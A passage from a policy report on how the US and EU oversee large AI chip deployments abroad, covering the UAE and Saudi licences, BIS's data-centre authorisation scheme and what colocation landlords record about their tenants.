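In April 2024 Microsoft agreed to invest $1.5 billion in G42. The two companies also signed an Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement, which, despite its name, is a contract between the companies, drawn up in close consultation with the American and Emirati governments (Microsoft, 2024). It sets binding standards for cybersecurity, export controls, data protection and responsible AI, according to the UAE Embassy's *The UAE-US AI & Advanced Tech Partnership*. Lim (2024) reported in *The White House explains why it liked Microsoft's investment* that the White House liked the deal because it displaced the Chinese technology company Huawei.

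The agreement gave Microsoft some of a regulator's responsibilities. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, joined G42's board, where he could learn about the business and object if G42 broke the terms. But Microsoft also profits when G42 grows. Heim and colleagues warned of the same conflict of interest between cloud companies and the AI developers they invest in.

Microsoft also has its own chips in the UAE, under separate US export licences, and measures them in equivalents of the A100, an older Nvidia chip. By late 2025, it had accumulated the equivalent of 21,500 A100s there, and licences approved that September let it ship the equivalent of 60,400 more. It had to meet cybersecurity and national-security conditions to get those licences. Semafor's *Microsoft says UAE AI chip approval ‘first step’ for Emirati access* reports that Microsoft saw its own licence as a step towards Emirati companies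 getting access to AI chips.

Chips that Microsoft runs in Abu Dhabi are open to much the same oversight as chips it runs in Virginia. The main difference is that the Emirati government controls the territory and could in principle enter the building or cut the power.

### The Abu Dhabi campus

In May 2025, during President Trump's visit to the Gulf, the US and UAE governments announced a campus in Abu Dhabi with five gigawatts of data-centre capacity. G42 would build the campus and operate it with several American companies, according to the Commerce Department's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025). The computing power would be reserved for American hyperscalers and approved cloud providers. The first part is Stargate UAE, a one-gigawatt cluster that G42 is developing with OpenAI, Oracle and other companies.

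This plan would keep a separate operator between the Emirati builder and the people who use the chips. It limits who can rent directly from the campus, but the approved cloud companies would have their own customers. The governments promised to work together on stronger know-your-customer checks for those customers but did not publish a standard.

The Commerce Department's announcement also leaves open who will own the chips. If an American company owns them, G42 is mainly a landlord. If G42 owns them and an American company only operates them, G42 could look for another operator or run them itself when the contract ends.

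Six people told Reuters that the UAE is revising its plan for the five-gigawatt campus after Iran's attacks on the region in 2026 led it to reconsider how and where to build critical infrastructure (The Straits Times, *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say*, 2026).

### Licences for G42 and Humain

The United States began approving large direct sales to Gulf companies on 19 November 2025. The Commerce Department's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* authorised G42 and Humain each to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips. Both companies had to meet "rigorous security and reporting requirements", and BIS would monitor compliance.

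The statement does not list those requirements, which BIS was still discussing with the companies when it announced the approvals. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether inspectors may enter the data centres, how often the companies must report, or whether they must name their customers.

Humain plans to rent out much of its computing power to cloud customers, including AI companies, government bodies and businesses. In October 2026 it announced 50 megawatts of capacity for an unnamed American client, and that capacity is due to start in June 2027. A regulator that wanted an outside check on the client's training runs would have to ask Humain, which the Saudi state owns.

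### Licence-free access for named companies

In July 2026 BIS relaxed its export controls on the UAE by moving it into Country Group A:5, which includes close American allies. Advanced AI chips still require a licence unless the recipient is on an approved list. Squire Patton Boggs' *US extends EAR enhanced favourable treatment to the UAE* explains that recipients must be approved by name, contrary to press reports that the whole country had become licence-free.

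The approved recipients, set out in the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026), fall into three groups:

- Emirati government agencies, with no expiry date. State-owned companies and government contractors do not qualify through them.
- G42 and its cloud company Core42, until 6 April 2027.
- Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI, along with their subsidiaries, with no expiry date.

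Other companies can ask BIS to add them, and the Commerce Secretary must decide within 30 days. This is separate from validated end-user authorisation, BIS's programme of advance approvals for data-centre operators.

A shipment avoids the licence requirement only if the final recipient and every end user are on the list. G42 therefore can't hand chips to an unapproved Emirati company without a licence. The condition probably has less effect on rentals, which BIS has traditionally not treated as exports. Separate controls on dangerous uses and users still apply, and the remote-access rule has since placed restrictions on large rentals to Chinese companies.

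The July rule does not repeat the security and reporting requirements of November 2025. G42 may still have to meet them for chips it bought under the earlier licence, and it may have privately agreed to similar terms for new ones. If it has not, it can buy more chips on looser terms than it accepted eight months earlier. The limit of 35,000 also does not restrict G42 while the exemption lasts.

To keep its approval after April 2027, G42 must either become an American company or apply again. The rule does not define "American company". Export-control experts have never seen such a clause and don't know whether registering in a US state would be enough or G42 would have to sell a majority stake, according to EnterpriseAM's *Will G42 become a US company?* (2026).

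If G42 became an American company, American courts could reach it more easily. The government would not necessarily learn more about its computing, because the United States has no general rule requiring its own companies to report large clusters or training runs.

| Chips | Owner | Operator | Who may rent | Published conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's, in the UAE | Microsoft | Microsoft | Microsoft's cloud customers | Cybersecurity and national-security terms in its licences |
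| Abu Dhabi campus | Not stated in the 2025 announcement | American companies, with G42 | American hyperscalers and approved cloud providers | Customer checks and measures against diversion |
| Sold to G42 | G42 | G42 and Core42 | No published list | Security and reporting under the 2025 licence; named recipients only since July 2026 |
| Sold to Humain | Humain | Humain | Businesses, AI companies, government bodies and one unnamed American client | Security and reporting; monitoring by BIS |

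### Announced and delivered chips

Nvidia's published specifications allow a rough comparison of these deals. An A100 can perform about 620 trillion 8-bit operations per second, an H100 about 2,000 trillion and a GB300 about 5,000 trillion. By this measure, one A100 is equivalent to about 0.31 H100s, and one GB300 to about 2.5.

On that basis, Microsoft's 81,900 A100-equivalents come to about 25,000 H100-equivalents (81,900 × 0.31). G42 and Humain could each buy 87,500 H100-equivalents (35,000 × 2.5), assuming that the Commerce Department counted single processors. Nvidia also uses the name GB300 for a module that holds two processors, and the figure would double if the department counted those modules instead.

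With its allowance, either company could complete the frontier training run in Heim and colleagues' example in about 62 days (90 × 60,000 / 87,500) if all the chips were in one well-connected cluster. But the two allowances together equal less than 1 per cent of the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents in the world at the end of 2025.

The size of Stargate UAE can be estimated from the power figures in Humain's latest plan. Humain expects about 6,000 Blackwell chips, the generation that includes the GB300, to use 14 megawatts, or roughly 2,300 watts each. At that rate, one gigawatt would supply about 430,000 chips, or 1.1 million H100-equivalents, about as many as Epoch AI estimates for Colossus 2.

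| Project | Chips | H100-equivalents | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, earlier licences | 21,500 A100-equivalents | 6,700 | In the UAE by late 2025 |
| Microsoft, September 2025 licences | 60,400 A100-equivalents | 18,700 | Licensed, with shipments reported |
| G42, November 2025 licence | Up to 35,000 GB300s | 87,500 | Approved; quantity delivered not published |
| Humain, November 2025 licence | Up to 35,000 GB300s | 87,500 | Approved; quantity delivered not published |
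| Humain, first phase of October 2026 plan | 6,000 Blackwell chips | 15,000 | Installation due to start in late 2026 |
| Humain, second phase | 21,000 Vera Rubin chips | At least 52,500 | Planned for 2027, subject to final agreements |
| Stargate UAE | About 430,000 (estimate) | About 1.1 million | Under construction |

The second phase of Humain's plan uses Vera Rubin, Nvidia's next generation of chips. The table counts each of these chips as one GB300, which understates their speed. The rows can't be added together because some of the chips in Humain's plan may use its 2025 allowance, and some of G42's may go into Stargate UAE.

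Deliveries are harder to establish than approvals. In May 2026 the UAE's ambassador in Washington confirmed that a first batch of advanced Nvidia chips had arrived and that more were on the way. The UAE Embassy does not say how many chips arrived or who received them. It expects the first 500 megawatts of the campus to open in 2026, whereas the companies behind Stargate UAE announced 200 megawatts for that year. The 35,000 chips in G42's original licence would use about 82 megawatts, less than half of the 200 megawatts announced.

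Humain has also announced plans to buy far more chips than it has installed. In November 2025 it said it would buy 600,000 Nvidia chips, according to *Gulf’s $AI Ambitions at Risk* (Hancock, 2026). The 6,000 chips due to be installed from late 2026 are 1 per cent of that number.

Another Emirati company, Abu Dhabi-based Aleria, is deploying 16,000 Nvidia chips in an expansion that includes a data centre in the United States, according to CairoScene's *Abu Dhabi's Aleria Deploys 16,000 Nvidia Chips to Boost Sovereign AI* (2026). BIS did not put Aleria on its approved list in July, so the company would need a licence or a later approval to receive advanced chips in the UAE.

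### How tightly the conditions bind

On paper, G42 and Humain accepted closer supervision than most American cloud customers do. To get their 2025 licences, the two Gulf companies had to agree to report to BIS and let it monitor their compliance. BIS also has an export-control officer in the UAE who works with local authorities to stop smuggling.

The United States can also refuse to approve the next shipment, a serious threat to a company that has built only a small part of what it has promised. The alternatives are poor, since no rival yet matches Nvidia's Blackwell chips for training, and chips from AMD and Qualcomm need the same American approval, according to EnterpriseAM's *A chip deadline and a war will test how much of its* (2026).

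G42 has offered to go further and is testing a system called the Common Operating Picture, which would use cryptography to track every workload on its clusters and every token (a small piece of text that a language model processes). American officials could check in real time that only authorised users had access. Jacob Helberg, the US Under Secretary of State for Economic Affairs, told Congress that the system would provide an "unprecedented level of transparency".

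If the system works, it would give the US government more information about G42's chips than it has about xAI's or Amazon's. But G42 volunteered to build it and presumably could stop using it. The public descriptions include no independent test and come from the Emirati and American governments, which both want the partnership to succeed. The system is meant to catch forbidden users, so it might not flag an approved customer training a dangerous model.

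Licence conditions also bind only as long as Washington is willing to enforce them. BIS gave G42 easier access less than eight months after approving its first large purchase. It explained the change by citing the UAE's help against Iran, its investments in the United States and its export controls, but did not report how well G42 had met the terms of its licence. The Middle East Institute's *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE Saudi Arabia* (2026) describes the 2025 approvals as part of a policy of "Compute Diplomacy", and a government that uses chips to strengthen an alliance will be reluctant to damage it over a missed reporting requirement.

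The United States has a lot to lose from a dispute with the UAE. The UAE has pledged to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States, and the American military bases it hosts have become more important since the war with Iran began. An Abu Dhabi investment company bought a 49 per cent stake in World Liberty Financial, the Trump family's cryptocurrency venture. Democratic lawmakers have questioned whether that purchase influenced the chip approvals.

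Mohammed Soliman of the Middle East Institute told EnterpriseAM that he found a complete reversal of American policy hard to imagine, even if Democrats won the House of Representatives, because American hyperscalers and the Gulf now depend on each other. Hancock reports that after Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, stepped down in November 2026, senior members of both parties in Congress called for tighter chip controls in the annual defence bill. But the executive branch decides on export licences, which limits Congress's direct power over the Gulf deals.

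Microsoft could close a cloud customer's account in Abu Dhabi on the day it decided to, but even a determined administration would have few ways to stop chips that G42 owns and is already running. If G42's approval expires in April 2027, it will need a licence for new chips, but the July rule does not require it to return or switch off the ones it has. BIS could fine G42 for breaking the terms of its licence or put it on the Entity List, but, as with Megaspeed, the installed chips would keep running.

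Licence terms are therefore strongest before delivery and weaken as the buyer accumulates chips. In late 2026 both Gulf companies still need far more chips than they have, so the United States has considerable influence if it chooses to use it. It has kept more influence over Humain, because Saudi Arabia still depends on a licence that BIS can revoke for a particular product or user. June Park, a political economist, told EnterpriseAM that the licence "may be ephemeral". The UAE's position is more secure, at least until April.

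### Why states want to own their chips

States want their own chips partly for prestige and partly because a decision made abroad can cut off public services or banking that run on a foreign cloud. The UAE still depends on foreign suppliers even with its own chips, since it needs American approval for new ones and gets much of its software from OpenAI, Microsoft and Oracle. But if a supplier refuses the next shipment, the existing services keep running. Owning chips would protect a state from a regulator in the same way.

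Privacy is another reason. Whoever controls a data centre can in theory see what runs inside it, which for a government could include tax records or military plans. Jesse Marks, head of the consultancy Rihla Research & Advisory, calls this the "panopticon effect". Anthropic has raised a similar commercial concern, warning that its cloud suppliers might learn about its business.

The UAE treats outside access as a security risk. Its head of cyber security, Mohamed Al Kuwaiti, said in November 2026 that data centres should be secured as "sovereign assets" and that protection must extend to every supplier with remote access to their systems (Khaleej Times, *UAE's AI build-out depends on a united approach*, 2026). An American operator or monitoring system would also need such access.

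The war has provided some evidence for both sides of this argument. In March 2026 attacks hit two Amazon Web Services facilities in the UAE. In September the company announced that it could not restore data held only in one of its zones there, so relying on a foreign cloud company had not kept that data safe. But a hyperscaler can usually move work to a data centre in another country, and Marks points out that a state running its own isolated site may have nowhere to move it.

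A "digital embassy" is a set of servers that a state keeps abroad under its own laws. Estonia stores copies of important government databases in Luxembourg, and Luxembourg's officials can't enter the data centre without Estonian permission. No Gulf state has one yet. If such sites held large numbers of AI chips, the host government would have a cluster on its territory that it had promised not to inspect.

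Soliman thinks the Gulf will gain independence gradually, by first making itself part of America's computing network. He describes sovereignty as a "spectrum of growing autonomy" that no single foreign power can fully control. G42 may soon have to choose between independence and being part of that network. If the United States insists that it become an American company, Emirati leaders will have to give up either control of their best-known technology firm or its easy access to chips. Park expects them to try to keep the company's present status rather than restructure it.

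### Europe's AI gigafactories

European governments also want computing power that foreign companies can't withdraw. In February 2025 the European Commission announced a €20 billion fund for AI gigafactories, very large data centres for training advanced models. It planned up to five, each with about 100,000 of the latest AI chips. If those chips matched the GB300, each site would have about 250,000 H100-equivalents and could perform 10^26 operations in about three weeks. Five sites would have about 1.25 million H100-equivalents, slightly more than the estimate for Stargate UAE.

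Partnerships of companies and public bodies would own the gigafactories, with private investors expected to provide most of the money. By June 2025 the European Commission had received 76 expressions of interest, which proposed 60 sites in 16 countries. These were informal proposals rather than bids. EU governments approved the legal basis for the gigafactories in January 2026, before the Commission had chosen any sites.

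BIS does not currently enforce its licence requirement for the most advanced chips against most European buyers, so a consortium of European companies building a gigafactory could normally buy 100,000 of these chips without agreeing to report to the United States. The gigafactories could therefore face fewer conditions on their hardware than Humain does.

The gigafactories would, however, operate under the EU's AI Act, so a developer training a large model at one would have the same duties as a developer that rented from Amazon. If a gigafactory's operator is independent of the developer, the operator's records could be used to check the computing figures that the Act requires the developer to document.

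The Commission would have mixed motives because it would help pay for the gigafactories while its AI Office supervised the models trained there. A failed gigafactory would embarrass the Commission, much as a dispute with G42 would embarrass the US government. But the Commission can write conditions into the funding agreements before it pays and before anyone orders the chips. It could require each consortium to verify its customers, record how many chips are used and for how many hours, and admit inspectors.

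## Validated end-user authorisation for data centres

About a year before it licensed chip sales to G42 and Humain, BIS adapted validated end-user authorisation (VEU) into a general scheme for data centres abroad. Under VEU, the US approves a named foreign recipient in advance, and that recipient can then receive controlled goods without a licence for each shipment. BIS had used an older version since at least 2007 for recipients in China, such as a Boeing composites factory in Tianjin, and had also opened it to India.

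Validated end-user authorisation for data centres took effect on 2 October 2024, and the Federal Register's *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* (2024) sets out its terms. In exchange for quicker deliveries, a data-centre owner would give the US Bureau of Industry and Security the names of its customers, protect its site, turn away certain users and admit American inspectors. These duties fell on whoever owned and ran the chips, whereas other proposals would place similar duties on cloud providers.

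### How an operator won approval

A data centre's operator or a company that wanted to supply it could apply for authorisation. The data centre had to be outside Country Group D:5 and in a country where advanced chips needed a US licence, which in 2024 included most of the Middle East. Each approval covered named sites in one country.

An approved operator could use the chips only at its own facility. It could move them between its approved sites in the same country but could not pass them to another local company, and it needed separate permission to send them abroad. The scheme was therefore for operators that owned their computing capacity. A developer that rented chips would appear in an application only as a customer.

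All applicants had to identify themselves and their owners. Data-centre operators also had to give BIS:

- a list of current and potential customers, unless a legal prohibition or other exceptional circumstances prevented it;
- details of any business with organisations on US sanctions and export-control lists;
- the security measures at each site, and the rules on which employees could enter the building or log in to the machines;
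- plans for cybersecurity, monitoring, staff security and the investigation of incidents;
- an account of how much computing power each kind of use would need;
- a description of the network and its service providers;
- measures to keep prohibited technology and vendors out of the supply chain.

BIS could have compared the account of computing needs with the operator's later reports. The exception for customer lists was a possible weakness, because a host country's secrecy law could excuse an operator from naming its customers, although BIS could still have turned such an operator down.

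The End-User Review Committee, with members from the Commerce, Defense, Energy and State departments, decided on applications. It considered the operator's record on export controls, its ability to prevent misuse and diversion of computing power, its ties to other companies, and the host country's own export controls. The committee could ask for a site visit before deciding. A refusal did not bar the operator from getting chips under ordinary licences.

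BIS also wanted assurances from the host government that operators would use the technology safely and securely. The rule's introduction told interested operators that their government would need to approach the Commerce and State departments. BIS's press release, *Commerce Updates Validated End User (VEU) Program for Eligible Data Centers* (2024), said only that the programme "may include" such assurances. The host government's support would have mattered in practice because American officials cannot force their way into a foreign data centre.

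If the committee agreed, BIS would send the operator a letter listing the permitted goods and the conditions. For example, the operator might have to keep out anyone working for a company on the Entity List, and limit the computing power it supplied to countries or companies of concern. An authorised operator could therefore have agreed to limit the computing power it rented to Chinese companies two years before the remote-access rule restricted such rentals.

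### Reports, inspections and withdrawal

Before the first shipment, the operator had to certify to the exporter how it would use the goods and that it would follow the rules. The exporter then had to list each shipment's contents in a written notice to the operator and keep a copy. Companies that re-exported chips from a third country also had to report the quantities and values to BIS twice a year. BIS could therefore have checked an operator's inventory against records written by others.

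The operator's own reports were due every 15 January and 15 July. They covered which chips it had received and when, how it was using its computing power, and who its customers were and what they used. BIS could demand to see the underlying records, including on site. Between reports, the operator had to tell BIS promptly about any material change to the information in its application.

BIS could revise, suspend or revoke an authorisation, in whole or in part. It used this power over the older scheme in September 2025, when it moved to remove Samsung's and SK hynix's chip factories in China from the list, as *BIS Says VEU Program Is Loophole* (Export Compliance Daily, 2025) reports. BIS had updated both companies' authorisations only two years earlier, after working closely with the South Korean government. BIS called the programme itself a loophole, so an authorised data centre could presumably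 have lost its status because policy changed, as well as for its own misconduct.

Revocation would probably do less harm to a data centre than to a chip factory, which needs a steady supply of controlled equipment. An operator that lost its status did not have to return its chips or switch them off, and the same was true under G42's approval in the UAE.

The conditions could also end without any decision about the operator. If a type of chip no longer needed a licence for the data centre's location, the operator was no longer bound by the conditions attached to those chips, even the ones it had already received, although BIS could still inspect the old records. A government that relaxed its export controls to please an ally would therefore also have released the ally's data centres from supervision.

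### Universal and national authorisations

In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, BIS issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which introduced a worldwide licence requirement for advanced chips. Mondaq's *Trump Administration Charts New Path On AI Export Controls* describes the rule's three groups of countries. A small group of close allies could import chips with few restrictions, 25 embargoed destinations could import almost none, and all other countries could import chips up to a limit.

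The rule would have made advance approval useful to operators in many more countries. It also divided data-centre VEU into universal and national authorisation. Universal authorisation let companies headquartered in the United States or a close ally build in many countries under one approval. National authorisation was for other operators and applied country by country.

Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* notes that holders of universal authorisation faced geographic limits on where they placed their computing power, while holders of national authorisation faced a limit on the chips available to them in each country. According to conditions published by the Bureau of Industry and Security, an American company with universal authorisation could place no more than half of its total AI computing power outside the United States, so its allowance abroad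 would have grown with the company.

The 50 per cent limit by itself would have let American companies place many of their chips abroad. CoreWeave, with just over a quarter of its contracted power outside the United States, would have met it. A hyperscaler with 2.2 million H100-equivalents, Epoch AI's lower estimate for Meta, could have placed 1.1 million abroad, about as many as Stargate UAE might hold. The rule would probably have steered foreign demand towards American cloud companies, which American courts can reach more easily than a state-backed owner.

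To show BIS that it met the limit on each reporting date, an American company would also have had to calculate its total computing power, including chips in the United States that needed no licence. Companies that wanted to expand abroad might therefore have given BIS much of the ownership information that Biden's order on large clusters had sought.

Small buyers could avoid authorisation. According to WilmerHale's comparison with the remote-access rule, the rule let companies ship low-volume orders of more than 24 million aggregate TPP without a licence. That is about 1,500 H100s, which could perform 10^25 operations in under eight months at the efficiency Heim and colleagues assumed.

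Both kinds of holder needed a credible plan for meeting physical, cyber and personnel security standards for large data centres, or a proven record of doing so, according to the copy of the guidelines in CustomsMobile's *Supplement No. 10 to Part 748*. An operator also needed a plan or record of complying with US export law and respecting human rights.

One condition barred authorised companies from training the most advanced models, whose weights the Diffusion Rule also controlled, outside the United States and its close allies without BIS's permission. They also needed permission to rent out computing power for such training to a company headquartered outside those countries. They could fine-tune an existing model, meaning train it further, using up to 25 per cent of the operations in its original training, or 2.5 × 10^25 operations for a model that took 10^26.

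This training condition applied to the authorised company's own parent and subsidiaries, so a developer could not avoid it by using its own chips, as it could have under the 2024 customer-identification proposal. But the condition concerned where a model was trained and for whom, so an American developer could train the same model in Texas without BIS's permission, even if it had not tested the model for safety.

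### Duties of an authorised owner

The table compares the scheme with the January 2024 customer-identification proposal. Some of the owner's duties depended on the conditions in its approval letter.

| Duty | Cloud provider under the 2024 proposal | Authorised data-centre owner | How BIS could verify the owner's account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record chips | None | Report inventory and delivery dates twice a year | Count the machines and compare sellers' records |
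| Record customers | Keep foreign customers' identities on file | Send BIS a customer list twice a year | Inspect contracts and accounts |
| Record use | Report large training runs by foreign customers | Describe how customers use the computing power | Inspect access and usage logs |
| Check customers | Verify identities and beneficial owners | Follow the procedures BIS approved | Review the procedures and sample the files |
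| Refuse service | Set rules for customers it cannot identify; obey orders to block accounts | Exclude listed parties and limit supply to countries of concern | Compare access logs with the approval letter |
| Report its own use | None | Describe how it uses its computing power | Inspect logs that the owner controls |

On paper, the authorised owner had to tell the government more than an American cloud provider would have had to, because its customer list went to BIS automatically. The 2024 VEU rule was vaguer than the proposal about how to check a customer. It set no ownership threshold like the proposal's 25 per cent. Instead, BIS would judge the procedures each operator described in its application.

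Verification was much weaker when an owner used its chips itself. An authorised owner that rented out chips could check on its customers, and BIS could inspect the owner. If the owner was also the user, BIS would be the only outside check, and the logs would come from the company under inspection. Sellers' records could show how many chips the owner had received but not what it had done with them.

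### An operator takes on a new customer

Suppose an operator in Qatar got approval under the October 2024 rule for a data centre with 20,000 H100s. On 1 February, a software company from Singapore asks to rent 2,000 of them. The company was not on the list of potential customers in the operator's application.

The operator would first check the customer against its own approval letter and the US lists of restricted parties. If it found no connection to a country of concern, the rule did not generally require it to ask BIS before signing the contract. It might have to report the new customer promptly if the contract counted as a "material change", which the rule did not define. A cautious operator would probably report a customer that took a tenth of its chips.

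Otherwise BIS would learn about the customer from the report due on 15 July. By then the 2,000 chips could have performed almost 10^25 operations, the EU AI Act's threshold. At the same rate per chip, a customer with 60,000 H100s at a larger site could complete a frontier training run of 10^26 operations in about two months, or 90 days on Heim and colleagues' more cautious estimate. Either way, the run would end before the operator's next report was due.

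Suppose a Chinese company buys the software company in May. The operator would have to stop serving the customer or reduce its allocation to whatever limit the approval letter set for countries of concern. The operator would have good reason to report the change of ownership to BIS at once. If it didn't, BIS could not learn of the change from sellers' records, because no chip had moved. BIS would have to find the new owner by inspecting the operator's files or using another source, as the Reuters journalists did when they found Shenzhen University in procurement documents.

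The remote-access rule, by contrast, would require the operator to get a licence to keep serving the customer, even if the operator had never joined a voluntary scheme. The 2,000 chips have about 32 million aggregate TPP, well above the rule's threshold of 12 million. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the rule also covers changes of use after export.

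### Few applicants and no known approvals

BIS expected about ten applications for data-centre VEU and estimated the paperwork using its general figure of 29.4 minutes per submission, or less than five hours for all ten. That is hardly enough time to write security plans for large data centres and list all their customers, though it may be enough to fill in the forms.

BIS does not appear to have published how many applications it received, and no approval of a data centre appears to have become public. BIS had said it would list each approved data centre by name and location in its regulations, so an approval would have been hard to keep secret. Microsoft, G42 and Humain seemed to be the kind of operators the scheme suited, but in 2025 all three received chips, or permission to buy them, under individual licences.

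Operators had little time to use the scheme before BIS changed its terms, 15 weeks after creating it. On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply with the Diffusion Rule, the Trump administration said it would rescind the rule and not enforce it in the meantime. It argued that the rule would have stifled American innovation and damaged diplomatic relations. Several large AI and technology firms had publicly criticised the rule, though other AI companies supported it.

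The announcement left the text of the regulations unchanged. The older licence requirements for the Middle East and China still applied, and CustomsMobile's copy of them still contained the universal and national guidelines in August 2026. A company could read the conditions for approval without knowing whether BIS would still consider an application. According to Morrison Foerster, it was unclear during this period which parts of the Diffusion Rule remained valid.

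The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) formally rescinded the Diffusion Rule in November 2026 as part of its remote-access rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). This probably ended the data-centre scheme altogether, rather than undoing only the January 2025 changes and restoring the October 2024 version, which predated the Diffusion Rule. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) lists the data-centre authorisation itself among the provisions that BIS removed, and Katten also says that the rescission covers the programme. Holland & Knight's list does not include the older VEU scheme for China and India.

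BIS still approves named recipients in the UAE in advance, but its rule there does not include the customer reports and inspections that data-centre VEU required.

### A voluntary scheme as a substitute

Data-centre VEU could have covered owners that oversight through cloud providers misses, but most of the large owners in the earlier cases did not need it. The table shows which of those owners could have used each version of the authorisation.

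| Owner | October 2024 version | January 2025 version |
|---|---|---|
| SpaceXAI, for its Memphis sites | No, because domestic sales need no export licence | No |
| CoreWeave, for its foreign sites | Only in countries that needed a licence | Yes, through universal authorisation |
| Megaspeed, in Singapore and Malaysia | No, because neither country then needed a licence | Possibly, through national authorisation, if no Chinese company controlled it |
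| G42 and Humain | Yes | Yes, through national authorisation |
| European gigafactories | No, for most sites | Little need in close-ally countries |

Where a licence was required, the scheme gave owners a good reason to cooperate. An operator that planned to install tens of thousands of chips over several years would avoid repeated applications and could promise its customers and lenders more reliable deliveries. In return, BIS could ask for inspections without a new treaty or act of Congress. An operator that violated the terms also stood to lose more than a single shipment.

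That incentive depended on how difficult BIS made it to get chips without VEU. Microsoft, G42 and Humain did not need VEU because the government was willing to approve individual licences. An operator with something to hide could also choose not to apply, and either accept slower deliveries or buy chips through intermediaries. BIS would probably have rejected an application from Megaspeed because its ownership was unclear, but rejecting it would not have helped BIS find out what was happening in the company's data centres.

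The scheme also relied heavily on what operators declared. An inspector could count 20,000 chips in a day or two with the operator's help, but finding out what a customer had trained over the previous six months would take technical staff and reliable logs. Heim and colleagues' work on chip workloads suggests that measurements of power use and network traffic could help. Operators had to describe how they monitored their systems, but the VEU rule did not require them to supply those measurements.

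With ten operators, BIS would have received about 20 reports a year and could plausibly have visited every operator. Dozens of neoclouds would have been harder to supervise, particularly if each had many sites. CoreWeave had 51 active data centres in June 2026, most of them presumably in the United States. American officials investigating just one company, Megaspeed, did not carry out an inspection until the year after they began.

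The scheme might have been more useful now than when BIS introduced it. The remote-access rule requires licences for advanced chips going to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for companies headquartered in the United States. Operators in those countries now have a reason to seek advance approval, just as BIS appears to have abolished the scheme. BIS can still write the scheme's duties into individual licences, including half-yearly customer lists and on-site reviews. It could also ask for chip-hours and power measurements, which would give inspectors better evidence than an operator's own description of its work.

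## Colocation operators and data-centre landlords

Regulators can trust a chip owner's reports more if another company holds records of the same machines. When the owner rents data-centre space, the landlord has some of those records. Some landlords are colocation operators with many tenants in one building, while others lease a whole data centre to a single tenant. In general, the more space a tenant rents, the less the landlord controls.

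### From a cabinet to a whole building

Equinix, an American colocation operator with data centres around the world, has a standard contract for American state and local governments and educational bodies. The contract gives the customer a licence to use space rather than a lease, and Equinix chooses where in the building that space is. A large AI company would probably negotiate its own terms, so the contract is only a guide to what it might sign.

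The smallest unit a customer can rent is usually a cabinet, a locked rack of machines. If a cabinet in a shared room has a card-and-PIN lock, Equinix runs the lock. A larger customer can rent a cage, a fenced area with its own door. Equinix normally controls the door and points a camera at it from inside the cage. The customer can pay to have the camera moved outside, or replace Equinix's access system with its own, but Equinix can still enter in an emergency.

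A tenant that leases a whole building can keep the landlord out almost completely. *Data Center Lease Considerations* (Bishop and Kuschel, 2026) explains that some landlords maintain everything except the tenant's own property, while others maintain only the structure, the building's systems and the common areas. Some tenants take on nearly all the maintenance so that the landlord has little reason to enter once the shell is built. Tenants may also insist that the landlord keep their identity secret.

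These leases can be very large. Applied Digital (2026) leases two data centres in North Dakota to CoreWeave, with capacities of 100 and 150 megawatts. At CoreWeave's 2024 average of 1,470 watts per chip, together they could power about 170,000 H100s.

| Space | Who controls the door | Who measures the power | Who provides network connections | Who maintains the machines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cabinet in a shared room | Colocation operator | Colocation operator | Colocation operator installs the cables; tenant manages the traffic | Tenant, with the operator's technicians on request |
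| Private cage | Usually the colocation operator | Colocation operator | Colocation operator installs the cables; tenant manages the traffic | Tenant, with the operator's technicians on request |
| Whole building | Often the tenant | Landlord or electricity company, depending on the lease | Landlord or tenant, depending on the lease | Tenant |

A colocation operator may itself rent space from another landlord. Equinix's *Turn Key Datacenter Lease* (2009), for example, made it a tenant in a shared data centre at 350 East Cermak Road in Chicago. The owner of such a building may know little about the operator's customers, so a regulator would learn more from whichever company controls physical access and measures power use.

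### What a landlord can see

A colocation operator that works as Equinix does can have records of:

- the tenant's legal name and the people it has authorised to enter;
- entries to the tenant's space, with video of the door;
- the electricity the tenant uses;
- deliveries and removals of equipment;
- cables that connect the tenant to other customers in the building.

The shipping records could be particularly useful for tracing chips. Customers should book deliveries to an Equinix data centre (an IBX) at least 24 hours ahead, or staff may turn the deliveries away, according to Equinix's *Inbound Shipments to an IBX*. Removals need the same notice. Under Equinix's *Outbound Shipments from an IBX*, staff track everything leaving through the lobby, and anything worth more than $1,000 leaving through the loading dock.

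Equinix can also inspect shipments and record the serial numbers of equipment worth $1,000 or more, which would include any server with H100s. Customers have to leave their boxes unsealed until staff have finished. The chips inside a server have different serial numbers from the one on its case, but the manufacturer's records may link them. A landlord may therefore know more about serial numbers than its limited role suggests, although Equinix's right to record them doesn't mean it has a complete list.

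The landlord knows much less about what the machines do. Under its contract, Equinix does not manage or monitor customers' equipment, watch the traffic on their cables or have access to their data. Customers need permission to sublicense their space, but a neocloud that rents out computing power over a network is not obviously doing so. Equinix's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2024) applies to people who use its services through a customer, but does not require the customer to name them. A neocloud could therefore serve hundreds of companies from one cage without telling Equinix who they are.

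A dispute in the Malaysian state of Johor shows that a landlord may not know, or have to find out, who uses the chips in its data centre. The New York Times reported that Megaspeed's subsidiary Speedmatrix ran Nvidia chips for the Chinese technology company Alibaba in a data centre owned by the Malaysian company YTL. Malaysiakini's *YTL Power denies Johor data centre facilitated Nvidia chip transfers to China* reports that YTL called the allegations about its role "completely untrue" and said that it supplied space, power, cooling and connectivity.

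The New York Times relied partly on five people familiar with the arrangement. According to *New York Times Alleges Alibaba Used NVIDIA AI Chips*, it also cited Infrawatch, an intelligence firm that found systems bearing Alibaba's name on YTL's network, including software for monitoring data-centre equipment remotely. The name doesn't prove who was using the chips, but it is a lead that an outside firm could find without entering the building. A landlord could look for the same signs if a law required it to.

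### How many chips can 10 megawatts run?

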